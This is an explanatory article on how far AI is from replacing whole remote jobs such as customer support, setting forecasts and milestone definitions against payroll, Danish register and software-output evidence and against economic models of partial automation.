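# When AI Could Replace Whole Digital Workers, and How That Differs from Its Near-Term Economic Effects

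## What it means to replace a whole digital worker

Whole-worker substitution happens when an AI system takes over all the duties of a job, so that the employer no longer needs a person in it. The term applies to jobs that people already do entirely through a computer, such as answering customers by phone and chat, keeping a company's books or writing its software. Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will be capable of this. Many economists instead study AI's near-term effects, which are how the AI already in use changes output, hiring, wages and employment while people keep their jobs.

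The effect of present AI on the economy is weak evidence about when a system could fill a whole job, and vice versa. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Customer Service Representatives*, projects that employment in that occupation will fall 5 percent between 2025 and 2035, with about 289,500 openings a year despite the decline. A headcount projection like this depends on demand for customer service and how fast firms change, as well as on the technology, so we can't infer from it the year in which software could do the entire job.

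OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, a test OpenAI built from realistic work tasks across the US economy. Yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) pointed out that the economic impact of AI was still muted that February. A forecast of layoffs based on the test score would have been wrong at that point, but the score is also evidence against treating the quiet labour market as proof that AI was weak.

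### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is one identifiable piece of work within a job, such as answering a ticket (a customer's logged request) or reconciling an account. The International Labour Organization defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs, or is "meant" to perform, for an employer or in self-employment. Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, uses the same definition. Including duties the person is only meant to perform matters for automation, because a duty that comes up twice a year is still part of the job. An occupation is a group of jobs with similar tasks and duties. Eurostat's *International standard classification of occupations (ISCO)* (2024) describes the international classification system as grouping jobs this way.

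A job is fully digital if a person can do all of it, including calls and messages, on a computer with an internet connection. Some jobs in an occupation can be fully digital while others are not. O*NET OnLine, the US government's database of occupations, lists fifteen tasks for customer service representatives. Most are digital or could be, but the list also includes comparing disputed merchandise with the original invoices and examining parts that a dealer says are defective, and 51 percent of the workers surveyed had face-to-face discussions every day. Someone who answers billing questions from home for a software company has a fully digital job, while someone who works at a shop's returns counter does not, though both may belong to this occupation.

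Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If AI could do or speed up twelve of an occupation's fifteen tasks, and each counted equally, the occupation's exposure would be 80 percent. Exposure alone does not predict job loss, because the employer may still need a person for the other three tasks, and the twelve may include some that a person would still do, only faster.

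An agent, in the AI sense, is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools and reacting to what happens. (Call centres also use the word for their human staff. To avoid confusion, the human worker in the example below is a "representative".)

### From helping with a task to filling the job

AI can enter a job at four levels. The remote support representative is a good test case because the work looks simple from the outside. O*NET describes it as giving "basic or scripted information" in answer to routine inquiries.

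At the lowest level, AI helps with a task. For example, when a customer writes that she was charged twice, the software finds the refund policy and drafts a reply, which the representative corrects and sends. The employer still needs a person for every ticket, but each person can get through more of them.

One level up, AI does whole tasks, such as handling address changes and order-status questions from start to finish without an employee reading them. People still handle everything else, including many of the angry callers (42 percent of representatives deal with unpleasant or angry people every day, according to O*NET). Someone also has to decide which tickets the software may close and check that its fixes worked. A firm might cut a team of ten to five this way. That would be a large near-term effect, but AI still could not fill any of the five remaining jobs.

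The third level is delivering a whole project, a bounded piece of work that starts with a brief and ends with a product. O*NET's list includes recommending improvements to billing methods so that the same complaint stops recurring. An agent could go through a quarter's billing complaints, trace their causes, rewrite the help pages and hand over a report. The employer would still need a person to notice that the project is worth doing, write the brief, judge the report and deal with whatever goes wrong after the new pages are up.

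An AI that replaces the representative works the whole shift on every channel. It learns about a new returns policy from a colleague's message in the team chat, calls back the customer whose claim is still open, and passes a grievance it cannot settle to the right department. It can rely on supervisors and other departments, as human representatives do, but it must need no more supervision than the person it replaced. If the firm has to hire someone to watch the system all day, the job still requires a human worker.

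The step from the third level to the fourth is easy to underestimate. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about software engineering from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person years or even decades, provided the results are easy and cheap to check and the work needs few new ideas. The post also puts the chance of fully automating AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 percent. These are one person's guesses, and the post calls them unstable, but they are consistent, because the first is about projects that someone has already specified and can cheaply verify, while the second covers everything the staff do, including deciding what to specify.

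The same gap appears in Epoch AI's newsletter, where the writer picked three tasks from their own job and forecast when AI would manage each. The writer gave even odds that AI would manage the last of them by about early 2029, but did not conclude that the job would be gone by then, partly because the work would shift. Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If AI came to write better ones, the staff would instead contribute the follow-up questions during the recording. Customer-support work could change in a similar way, with representatives spending more of their day on the cases that the software sends back.

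### The drop-in remote worker

The best-known description of the fourth level is the "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that a firm can onboard and give work to like a new remote employee, with little redesign of the firm. The idea traces to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays published that June. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and later founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to his speaker's biography for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a seminar held that September. He therefore had a financial stake in the general direction of his forecast, but this doesn't affect whether the concept is useful.

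The concept appears in the first essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. Aschenbrenner argues there that the models of 2024 already had much of the raw ability for office work, but that fixable handicaps kept that ability from being useful. He names three things to fix.

Onboarding comes first. He compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to a smart new hire who arrived five minutes ago and has read none of the company's documents or message history. Such a person is of little use at first but becomes much more useful within a month. He thought developers might get the same result by giving a model a very long context, so that it could take in a great deal of company material at once.

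The next handicap is the length of time a model can work on one task. Aschenbrenner measures this in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. He assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens. He estimates that models at the time could use hundreds of tokens coherently, equivalent to a few minutes of thought, while a project lasting months would take millions. Closing that gap means teaching a model to plan, notice its errors and recover from them.

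The third is computer use, which means operating ordinary programs as a person does, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. With this ability, a model could join video calls, send email, read shared documents and use whatever software the firm already has.

Together, these make an agent that joins the company, goes through onboarding and messages its colleagues on Slack (a workplace chat program). It can be given a big project, work on it alone for the equivalent of weeks, and deliver the finished work.

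Aschenbrenner is emphatic that a better chatbot would be different from a digital worker. However clever the chatbot, a person still has to break the work into questions, supply the background each time, act on the answers and remember what happened last week. In the support example, a perfect chatbot is still a level-one tool if a representative has to paste each complaint into it and issue the refund by hand. Aschenbrenner allowed that if the fixes fell short, the world might be left with "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers".

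"Drop-in" is narrower than whole-worker substitution because it also implies that the firm doesn't have to reorganize around the AI. An employer could replace all its support representatives by rebuilding the department around AI, with new databases and new rules about who may issue refunds, without using anything that resembles a remote colleague. Drop-in workers are attractive because they would make this rebuilding unnecessary, which is why Aschenbrenner expects a sudden jump in commercial use.

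Companies now sell AI products as employees. Junior, an "AI employee" from the startup Kuse AI, works through phone, email, Slack and Zoom, according to NDTV. Bloomberg Law's *Meet the New AI Coworker Who Won't Stop Snitching to Your Boss* (2026) opens with Junior sending messages at 5:47 one morning to point out that nobody had followed up on three sales proposals. A colleague might do the same, but chasing follow-ups is only one task. *What I Learned Onboarding Our AI Project Manager* (2026), from the newsletter publisher Every, is more informative. It reports that Every's AI project manager saved 15 hours a week, but that getting it up to speed was "harder than hiring a human". This is thin evidence, because it is one firm's account of its own tool and the firm also has a consulting business. Still, a system that takes more onboarding than a person is not yet a drop-in worker.

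### Removing the humans

Job titles and product names are a poor guide to whether AI has filled a job. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has proposed a cleaner test, which involves imagining the humans gone and asking how far output would fall. Cotra (2026) observes in *Six milestones for AI automation* that in every major sector, the fall would always have been 100 percent. Modern farms have tractors and combine harvesters, but if no human could do any farm work, the machines would stand idle and everyone would starve.

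She marks three thresholds beyond that point. Let *h* be the fraction of output that would be lost if the humans were removed, and *a* the fraction that would be lost if the AI were removed instead.

- **Adequacy** is the first point at which *h* drops below 1. The machines can produce something unaided, however slowly and badly.
- **Parity** is the first point at which *a* exceeds *h*, so that losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people. Humans may still be better at many important subtasks.
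- **Supremacy** is the first point at which *h* falls below zero: output would rise if the humans left. Chess is already like this for anyone who wants the most wins per dollar.

The two fractions need not add up to 1, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra guesses that giving up farm machinery would cut yields by well over 90 percent, which would put *a* above 0.9 in farming, while *h* is still exactly 1. A tool's usefulness is therefore a poor measure of its independence. For example, software that doubles a representative's output might resolve nothing on a day when no representative logs in.

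Cotra's milestones concern two domains, AI research and AI production (the chips, factories and power plants that AI runs on). She notes that the thresholds could in theory apply to any sector, but applying them to a single office job extends her idea. Adequacy is too weak a threshold here. A support desk with no representatives would still resolve some tickets, such as password resets handled by a web page, but that wouldn't mean the representatives had been replaced. How long the desk can run unattended also matters. It might do well for a week and then fail as products and policies changed, much as Cotra thought in April 2026 that AI agents left alone with AI research would probably get stuck within weeks.

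Supremacy is a stricter standard than an employer would apply. At the median wage of $21.53 an hour that the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives for May 2025, ten full-time representatives cost about $448,000 a year. Suppose their work is worth $1.5 million a year to the firm. Replacing them would save the firm money if the lost output and the additional AI work together cost less than $448,000, or about 30 percent of the value of their work. An employer could therefore rationally replace all ten while people were still better at parts of the job, and when it did so would depend on wages and the cost of mistakes as well as on the AI's abilities.

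Cotra made a similar choice when she earlier defined AI research and development as fully automated once the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25 percent of its rate of progress. She calls that number "pretty arbitrary". For people who expect powerful AI within a few years, she writes, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast, the time by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. For example, her own rough guesses in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, are that AI will reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year, which puts supremacy more than twice as far off as adequacy.

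Looser definitions are even more open to interpretation. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". At the start of 2026, Cotra disputed in Planned Obsolescence the commentator Dean Ball's claim that an existing model, Claude Opus 4.5, already met this definition. Aschenbrenner gives 2027 as the date for both a system that can do the work of an AI researcher and a system that can do every job people could do remotely, but only the second would have to be able to do a support representative's job.

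## What current AI has done to output and jobs so far

AI that can do only part of a job still changes how much a firm produces and whom it hires. Economists studying payroll records, government registers and programmers' activity logs have so far found big gains on single tasks but much smaller ones in finished work. Pay has barely changed and overall employment has held up, but employment of young people has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers disagree about how much of that fall AI caused.

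### How partial automation reaches the statistics

If a support desk has ten representatives and AI lets each of them close 20 percent more tickets an hour, the same workload takes about 8.3 people. What the firm does with the spare time determines which statistic changes and how soon.

| What the firm does | Statistic that would move | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everyone and clears tickets faster | Output per hour | None in the firm's own records; years in national figures, where a small gain is hard to tell from noise |
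| Leaves vacancies unfilled | Hires and headcount by age and occupation | About two months in payroll data; more than a year in the largest household survey |
| Lays people off | Separations (workers leaving their employer) and unemployment | One or two months |
| Charges less | Price indexes | Months to years, as contracts come up for renewal |
| Attracts more business | Sales, then employment in the occupation | Often years |

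Leaving vacancies unfilled is the easiest way to shrink a team. If two representatives quit each year, a team of ten falls to eight within twelve months without dismissing anyone. Applicants, many of them young, lose out instead, and they never appear in the firm's records.

Payroll data are timely enough to show recent changes in employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reported in August on jobs through June, while the newest American Community Survey available for comparison covered 2024. The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, is more up to date than the American Community Survey but includes too few people of any one age and occupation to give stable estimates.

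Lower prices and new demand can offset job losses or even reverse them. Suppose wages are the desk's only cost and it passes the whole saving on to customers, so that a ticket costs 17 percent less. The number of people it needs is then 10 × 1.2^(ε − 1), where ε is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which demand grows when the price falls by 1 percent. The desk needs 9.1 people if ε is 0.5, still needs 10 if it is 1, and needs 12 if it is 2. The same software could therefore reduce jobs in one occupation and increase them in another.

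### Far more code, somewhat more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) puts most estimates of AI's effect on productivity in single tasks at 15 to 50 percent. In one of the best-known studies, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond looked at about 5,000 customer-support representatives and found that AI helped the least experienced most. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) notes the same pattern in other experiments. The effect on junior hiring is still unclear, since a firm might hire more novices because they become useful sooner, or fewer because it needs fewer people overall.

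Software is where researchers can best follow a gain from a single task to the finished product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer within a year. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

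Other things also changed at the company over those months, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same over that period. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Some of it came as soon as a developer started, but most of it built up with use. Two alternative methods, which compare AI users only with people who had not yet started, gave increases of 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows over time. It seems fairly safe to say that AI raised output at this company, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The company also placed no limits on AI spending, so most firms would probably see a smaller increase.

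The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But code review came under strain. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with reviewer comments fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is reassuring, though it is a coarse measure of quality.

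A pull request is only an intermediate product. Demirer and colleagues followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through to released software. Many developers use AI privately, so current "non-users" make a poor comparison group. The researchers matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

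| Activity per developer | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each step towards a usable product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the remaining human work, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that human work. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. When it is below 1, the scarcer one limits output, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers' time.

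The gain shrinks further when the software reaches the public. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch has not increased in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data also exclude software that companies write for internal use, which might provide much of the benefit.

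### New tasks at the same pay in Denmark

If AI makes workers more productive, they might expect to earn more. Denmark is a good place to check this because its authorities record earnings and hours for every job each month. Working with Statistics Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, customer-support specialists and teachers. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered the later round, in late 2024. The researchers linked the answers to the official records and compared AI users with similar non-users, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

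Workers who used AI with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than comparable non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. After Humlum and Vestergaard adjusted for this earlier gap, the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and their estimates rule out an average change of more than 2 percent by the end of 2024. Even people who said AI saved them over an hour a day did no better. When asked directly, 97.7 percent of users said AI had made no difference to their earnings.

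The savings were small for most people. In the first version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average at 3 percent of working time, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Most users (85 percent) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of those tasks existed only because of AI, such as marketing staff refining AI drafts and teachers working out which pupils had used AI for their homework. At workplaces that promoted AI, about 17 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with 8 percent elsewhere.

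AI users did differ from non-users in one recorded outcome, as they were more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Part of this may be that people find a chatbot handy when they start unfamiliar work. There were too few switchers to affect the average.

The study's main weakness is its age. Its records stop in December 2024, so the results cover chatbots that answered questions and drafted text. They provide little evidence about the agents that Demirer and colleagues tracked into 2026.

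### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The most worrying evidence comes from the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from ADP, the country's largest payroll processor. The data cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms with continuous records from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Workers in their late thirties and older showed no comparable gap. Young workers are under a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the total. Employment at all ages rose about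 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

The shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, as when a support desk leaves vacancies unfilled. Young workers already in those jobs left or lost them less often than before. Base pay barely changed, though the records exclude bonuses and shares.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts requests to the company's model, Claude, into automating use, in which a person hands over the whole task, and augmenting use, in which the person and the AI work on it together. Employment growth among young workers was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where automating use was one standard deviation higher. Augmenting use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment and a slightly positive one with employment of people over 40. A general slump in office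 hiring wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. But the index describes the users of one company's products, who may not resemble the employers in the payroll data.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* repeats the main calculations every month, and the pattern persisted in October 2026. Employment of customer service representatives had fallen among those aged 22 to 30 and grown among older workers. Among software developers, the steepest losses were at ages 22 to 25.

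### AI, interest rates or over-hiring?

Interest rates are another possible explanation, since they started rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using firms with records going back to 2018. Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, or 17.8 points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Their measure of sensitivity relies on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods industries, so it may understate how much higher rates hurt office work. But the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

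Pandemic over-hiring is a more plausible explanation, at least for the early part of the decline. Exposed occupations gained 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The gain was gone by November 2022, so a return to normal can't explain the roughly 17 points lost since then. The results also hold up when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded. Still, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that with the broadest set of controls, used in a February 2026 version of the study, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024. It thinks the earlier declines probably had causes other than AI.

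Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation weakens the result most, shrinking the 17.9-point gap to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8.0 points, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. It isn't clear which figure to prefer. If the pandemic damaged graduates' skills, the education adjustment removes a rival cause of the gap. But generative AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect.

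The two main studies comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't reached different results. Young people's share of employment fell in Denmark too, by about 0.6 percentage points, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference between workplaces that encouraged AI use and those that didn't. Their estimates imply that this encouragement could account for at most 0.14 percentage points of the fall. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises work by Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, who found that junior employment in the US dropped sharply at firms that adopted AI. The results may differ partly because the studies define adoption differently. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger inferred it from job advertisements, which probably identify firms making a serious investment, while a Danish manager who encourages staff to try a chatbot may have changed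 very little else.

The ADP sample may also not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their revised paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices since they improved their data. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

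On this evidence, interest rates look like a minor cause, and over-hiring mainly explains what happened before 2023. AI probably accounts for some of the gap that has opened since 2024. How much is very uncertain, because the payroll estimates range from about 8 to 18 points depending on the controls, and the national figure may well be lower.

### The wider economy in 2026

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no spike in new graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. They studied June to August because new graduates' unemployment is especially high in those months, and 2026 because it might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. Counting people who had stopped looking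 but still wanted a job added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate but did not change the conclusion.

This is compatible with the payroll findings. A graduate who can't find a programming job and goes to work in a hospital office instead is employed, so the unemployment rate doesn't reflect the change. Fairlie and Wu also looked at recent graduates in general, many of whom never wanted a job highly exposed to AI.

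Stanford's AI Economic Indicators track 12 US statistics that should move if AI is starting to cause explosive growth. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of this, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of the two strong indicators, the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, should be interpreted with care because it has been rising since long before generative AI. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that doesn't come from extra labour and equipment, was no faster than in other recent years.

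More businesses worldwide say they cut staff because of AI over the past year than say they added staff, according to De Lima, Johnston and Malin, writing for the data company S&P Global. The gap was 5 percentage points overall and 8 points among large companies. Their previous report had found a neutral or slightly positive balance. These figures count firms, not jobs, so they don't show how many jobs AI eliminated.

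It is hard to know how much weight to give a company's statement that AI caused its job cuts. De Lima and colleagues found that 83 percent of the companies in a global share index of about 1,200 large firms had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. AI can't plausibly explain all of those declines, and some firms may blame AI because it sounds better than weak sales.

AI is widely used, but its returns are uneven. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys showing that close to half of US workers use it. Stanford's indicators show personal and work use generally rising, although some recent workplace surveys point to a decline. Businesses told S&P Global that only 37 percent of the AI projects they had started in the past year were live and delivering value, and 46 percent were on track to pay for themselves within twelve months.

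### Why these effects make poor forecasts

The small aggregate effects don't show that whole-worker substitution is far off, because a careful study of one generation of AI can easily come out after the next is in use. The best evidence on pay describes the tools of 2024, which have changed a great deal since. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete raised commits by 40 percent, and that adding the two kinds of agent brought the total increase to 180 percent.

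Human bottlenecks also hide progress in AI. As long as people have to review the code and manage the release, a much better coding system adds little to the number of releases. Output would look much the same whether AI was years away from doing the remaining work or would be able to do it with the next model. Most firms also aren't trying to remove people from the process. In S&P Global's research, only 24 percent of organisations gave headcount reduction as a goal of their AI projects, and 22 percent of the projects aimed for a system that runs without human involvement.

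Visible effects are also weak evidence that substitution is near, since a team can shrink while AI still can't fill any of the remaining jobs. Firms may stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do later, so hiring figures may partly reflect managers' beliefs about AI. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest such expectations as one possible reason junior employment fell at Danish workplaces that hadn't adopted AI.

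At the company that He and colleagues studied, for example, AI was credited with about 90 percent of pull requests by April 2026, according to the company's own labels. But total pull requests had tripled while the number per developer had doubled, so about 50 percent more people must have been submitting code.

If AI were replacing whole workers, firms would stop filling jobs at every level of experience, including the jobs of people who check the AI's work, without output falling. In October 2026, the number of experienced software developers and customer service representatives at the employers in Stanford's dashboard was still higher than when ChatGPT was released.

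## Why automating most of a job differs from automating all of it

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "then everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Workers would become far more productive, and the remaining work would grow to fill their day. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, points out that for lawyers in this position there might instead be less legal work to do, and clients might need fewer of them. The outcome depends on how much more work customers want and on how the job's tasks fit together. But in both cases, some of the job is left for people to do.

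### The arithmetic of a partly automated job

Let *s* be the share of working time that AI takes over, and *r* the time a person spends reviewing each hour's worth of that work. Work that used to take a support representative one hour now takes 1 − *s* hours on the remaining tasks plus *rs* hours of review. Each worker's output therefore rises by the factor

*m* = 1/(1 − *s* + *rs*).

If AI takes over tasks that fill 90 percent of a worker's time and each automated hour needs 12 minutes of checking (*s* = 0.9, *r* = 0.2), each original hour of work still requires 0.10 + 0.18 = 0.28 hours of human time, and *m* is about 3.6. Almost two thirds of that remaining time is review, so reliability matters a great deal. Halving the review time would raise *m* to 5.3, while automating the last 10 percent of the work with the same checking per automated hour would raise it only to 5.

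The effect on headcount depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. In the earlier support-desk example, each worker handles *m* times as much work, wages are unchanged and are the only cost, and customers get the whole saving. The price therefore falls to 1/*m* of its old level, and demand grows by the factor *m*^ε, where ε is the price elasticity. Employment changes by the factor *m*^(ε − 1). With *m* at 3.6, employment rises about 89 percent if ε is 1.5 and falls about 47 percent if ε is 0.5, so a desk of ten representatives would grow to 19 or shrink to about five.

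The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, demand doesn't grow, and the firm needs 2.8 representatives instead of ten, whatever ε is. Real firms also pay for offices and computing, so prices fall by a smaller percentage than labour costs do. And the formula applies one elasticity to the whole 72 percent price cut, although customers who would use more support at a slightly lower price may run out of questions long before the price falls that far.

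### What happens when no human time is left

The simple formula gives absurd results close to full automation. If AI did 99 percent of the work and nobody had to check it, *m* would be 100, and with ε at 1.5 the desk would grow from ten representatives to 100. At 99.99 percent, it would grow to 1,000. But at 100 percent, the desk would need no representatives, however many tickets arrived, because no ticket would take any human time.

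The formula fails because it lets the price of output fall almost to zero, so demand grows without limit. Adding a small running cost for the AI fixes this. If the AI costs 5 percent of the original labour cost per ticket, and *h* is the fraction of the original human time still needed, the price becomes *h* + 0.05 times its old level, and employment changes by the factor *h*(*h* + 0.05)^(−ε).

| Human time still needed per ticket | Representatives if ε = 0.5 | Representatives if ε = 1.5 |
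|---|---|---|
| 100% (before AI) | 10 | 10 |
| 28% | 4.9 | 14.8 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 17.2 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The pattern in the right-hand column doesn't depend on the 5 percent figure, which is only an illustration. When demand is elastic, employment rises until most of the job is automated, then collapses. Near the end, the AI's running cost makes up most of the price, so cutting the remaining human time brings in little new business while still removing jobs. Employment growth in a heavily automated occupation is therefore poor evidence that it is safe.

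The zero in the last row assumes that the employer uses AI for everything. Pedro Serôdio, in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, argues that people could keep some work even if AI were cheaper at every task, because firms would do better to use scarce computing power for whatever AI does best. That would give employers a reason to keep a worker whom AI could replace, but it wouldn't preserve jobs they had already automated completely.

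### When one poor step spoils the whole

The arithmetic so far has ignored quality, which is central to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory. The theory is named after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which turned brittle in record cold and leaked, destroying the shuttle (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). In an O-ring job, the qualities of the separate tasks multiply. If ten tasks are each done at 95 percent of full quality, the result is only about 60 percent of full quality. If nine are done perfectly and one at 10 percent, the result is 10 percent.

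In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas gives a version where the quality of a task is proportional to the time spent on it. With ten equal tasks, automating one gives each of the other nine 11 percent more time, which multiplies the value of the total output by (10/9)^9, or about 2.6. Before counting the cost of the machine, the firm therefore gains even if the machine does its task only 39 percent as well as the person did.

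By the time only one task is left, the worker spends all day on it and, in this model, does it ten times as well as at the start. A machine has to match that performance or output falls. The model exaggerates, since ten times the attention surely doesn't make a refund decision ten times better. But it seems right that AI must eventually replace a specialist in the task that was hardest to automate.

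Employers also have the most to gain from automating a job's last task. Imas imagines that automating a task costs $10 million. If the job has 19 other tasks, the firm spends the money and still needs the worker, but if this is the only task left, it saves the entire wage. So the last task may stay unautomated for a long time and then be automated quickly once a good enough machine exists. A reader commenting on Imas's essay says the worker becomes more and more valuable before suddenly losing that value.

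Partial automation can also advance abruptly. Gans and Goldfarb find that even if AI improves smoothly, firms may have to automate several tasks together for it to pay. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result by looking at the order of the work. Automating a step is worth more if AI can also do the steps next to it. For example, software that approves a refund saves little time if a representative still has to gather the evidence beforehand and enter the payment afterwards.

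The O-ring theory predicts that wages can rise while some tasks remain unautomated, provided the machines are good enough. It also implies that exposure scores overstate job losses, since they add up tasks as if each were independent. Employment could still fall, depending on demand. Gans adds that wages become harder to predict once full automation looks credible, because the worker is contributing more than ever but the firm can increasingly threaten to do without them.

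### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, works with a milder assumption, in which a badly done task limits the total without spoiling everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use it to model the growth of the whole economy, but the same mathematics applies inside a job. If Yᵢ is the amount of task *i* that gets done, total output is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)),

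where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They take σ to be below 1, which makes every task essential.

Suppose a job has two tasks, drafting replies and settling disputes, and σ is 0.5. The formula reduces to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). With 100 units of each task, output is 50. If AI increases drafting tenfold, output rises to about 91, and even unlimited drafting would raise it only to 100. Producing more than that would require settling more disputes. Jones gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

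The scarce task earns the high return, so wages can rise as long as people do that task. In his slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones suggests that automating 75 percent of a job's tasks can raise pay, while automating all of them lowers it. His examples are radiologists for the first case and Uber drivers for the second. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more. These examples illustrate the theory but don't test it, since a growing need for scans could also have raised radiologists' pay. Weak links explain why a person stays in the process, but not how many people do. A desk with unlimited drafting might hire more dispute handlers, or it might already have enough.

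### Whether AI takes the expert part or the routine part

In Jones's theory, the same people keep doing the tasks that remain. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, ask who would be qualified to do them. In their model, each worker must do every task in the occupation that isn't automated. Experts can do the simple tasks, but less expert workers can't do the hard ones. If automation removes the simple tasks, fewer people qualify for the harder job that remains, so wages rise and employment falls. If it removes the hard tasks, more people can do the job, so employment rises and wages fall.

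Computers heavily changed the work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the US between 1980 and 2018, but in different ways. They took over much of the accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them with the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks and kept counting and stocking.

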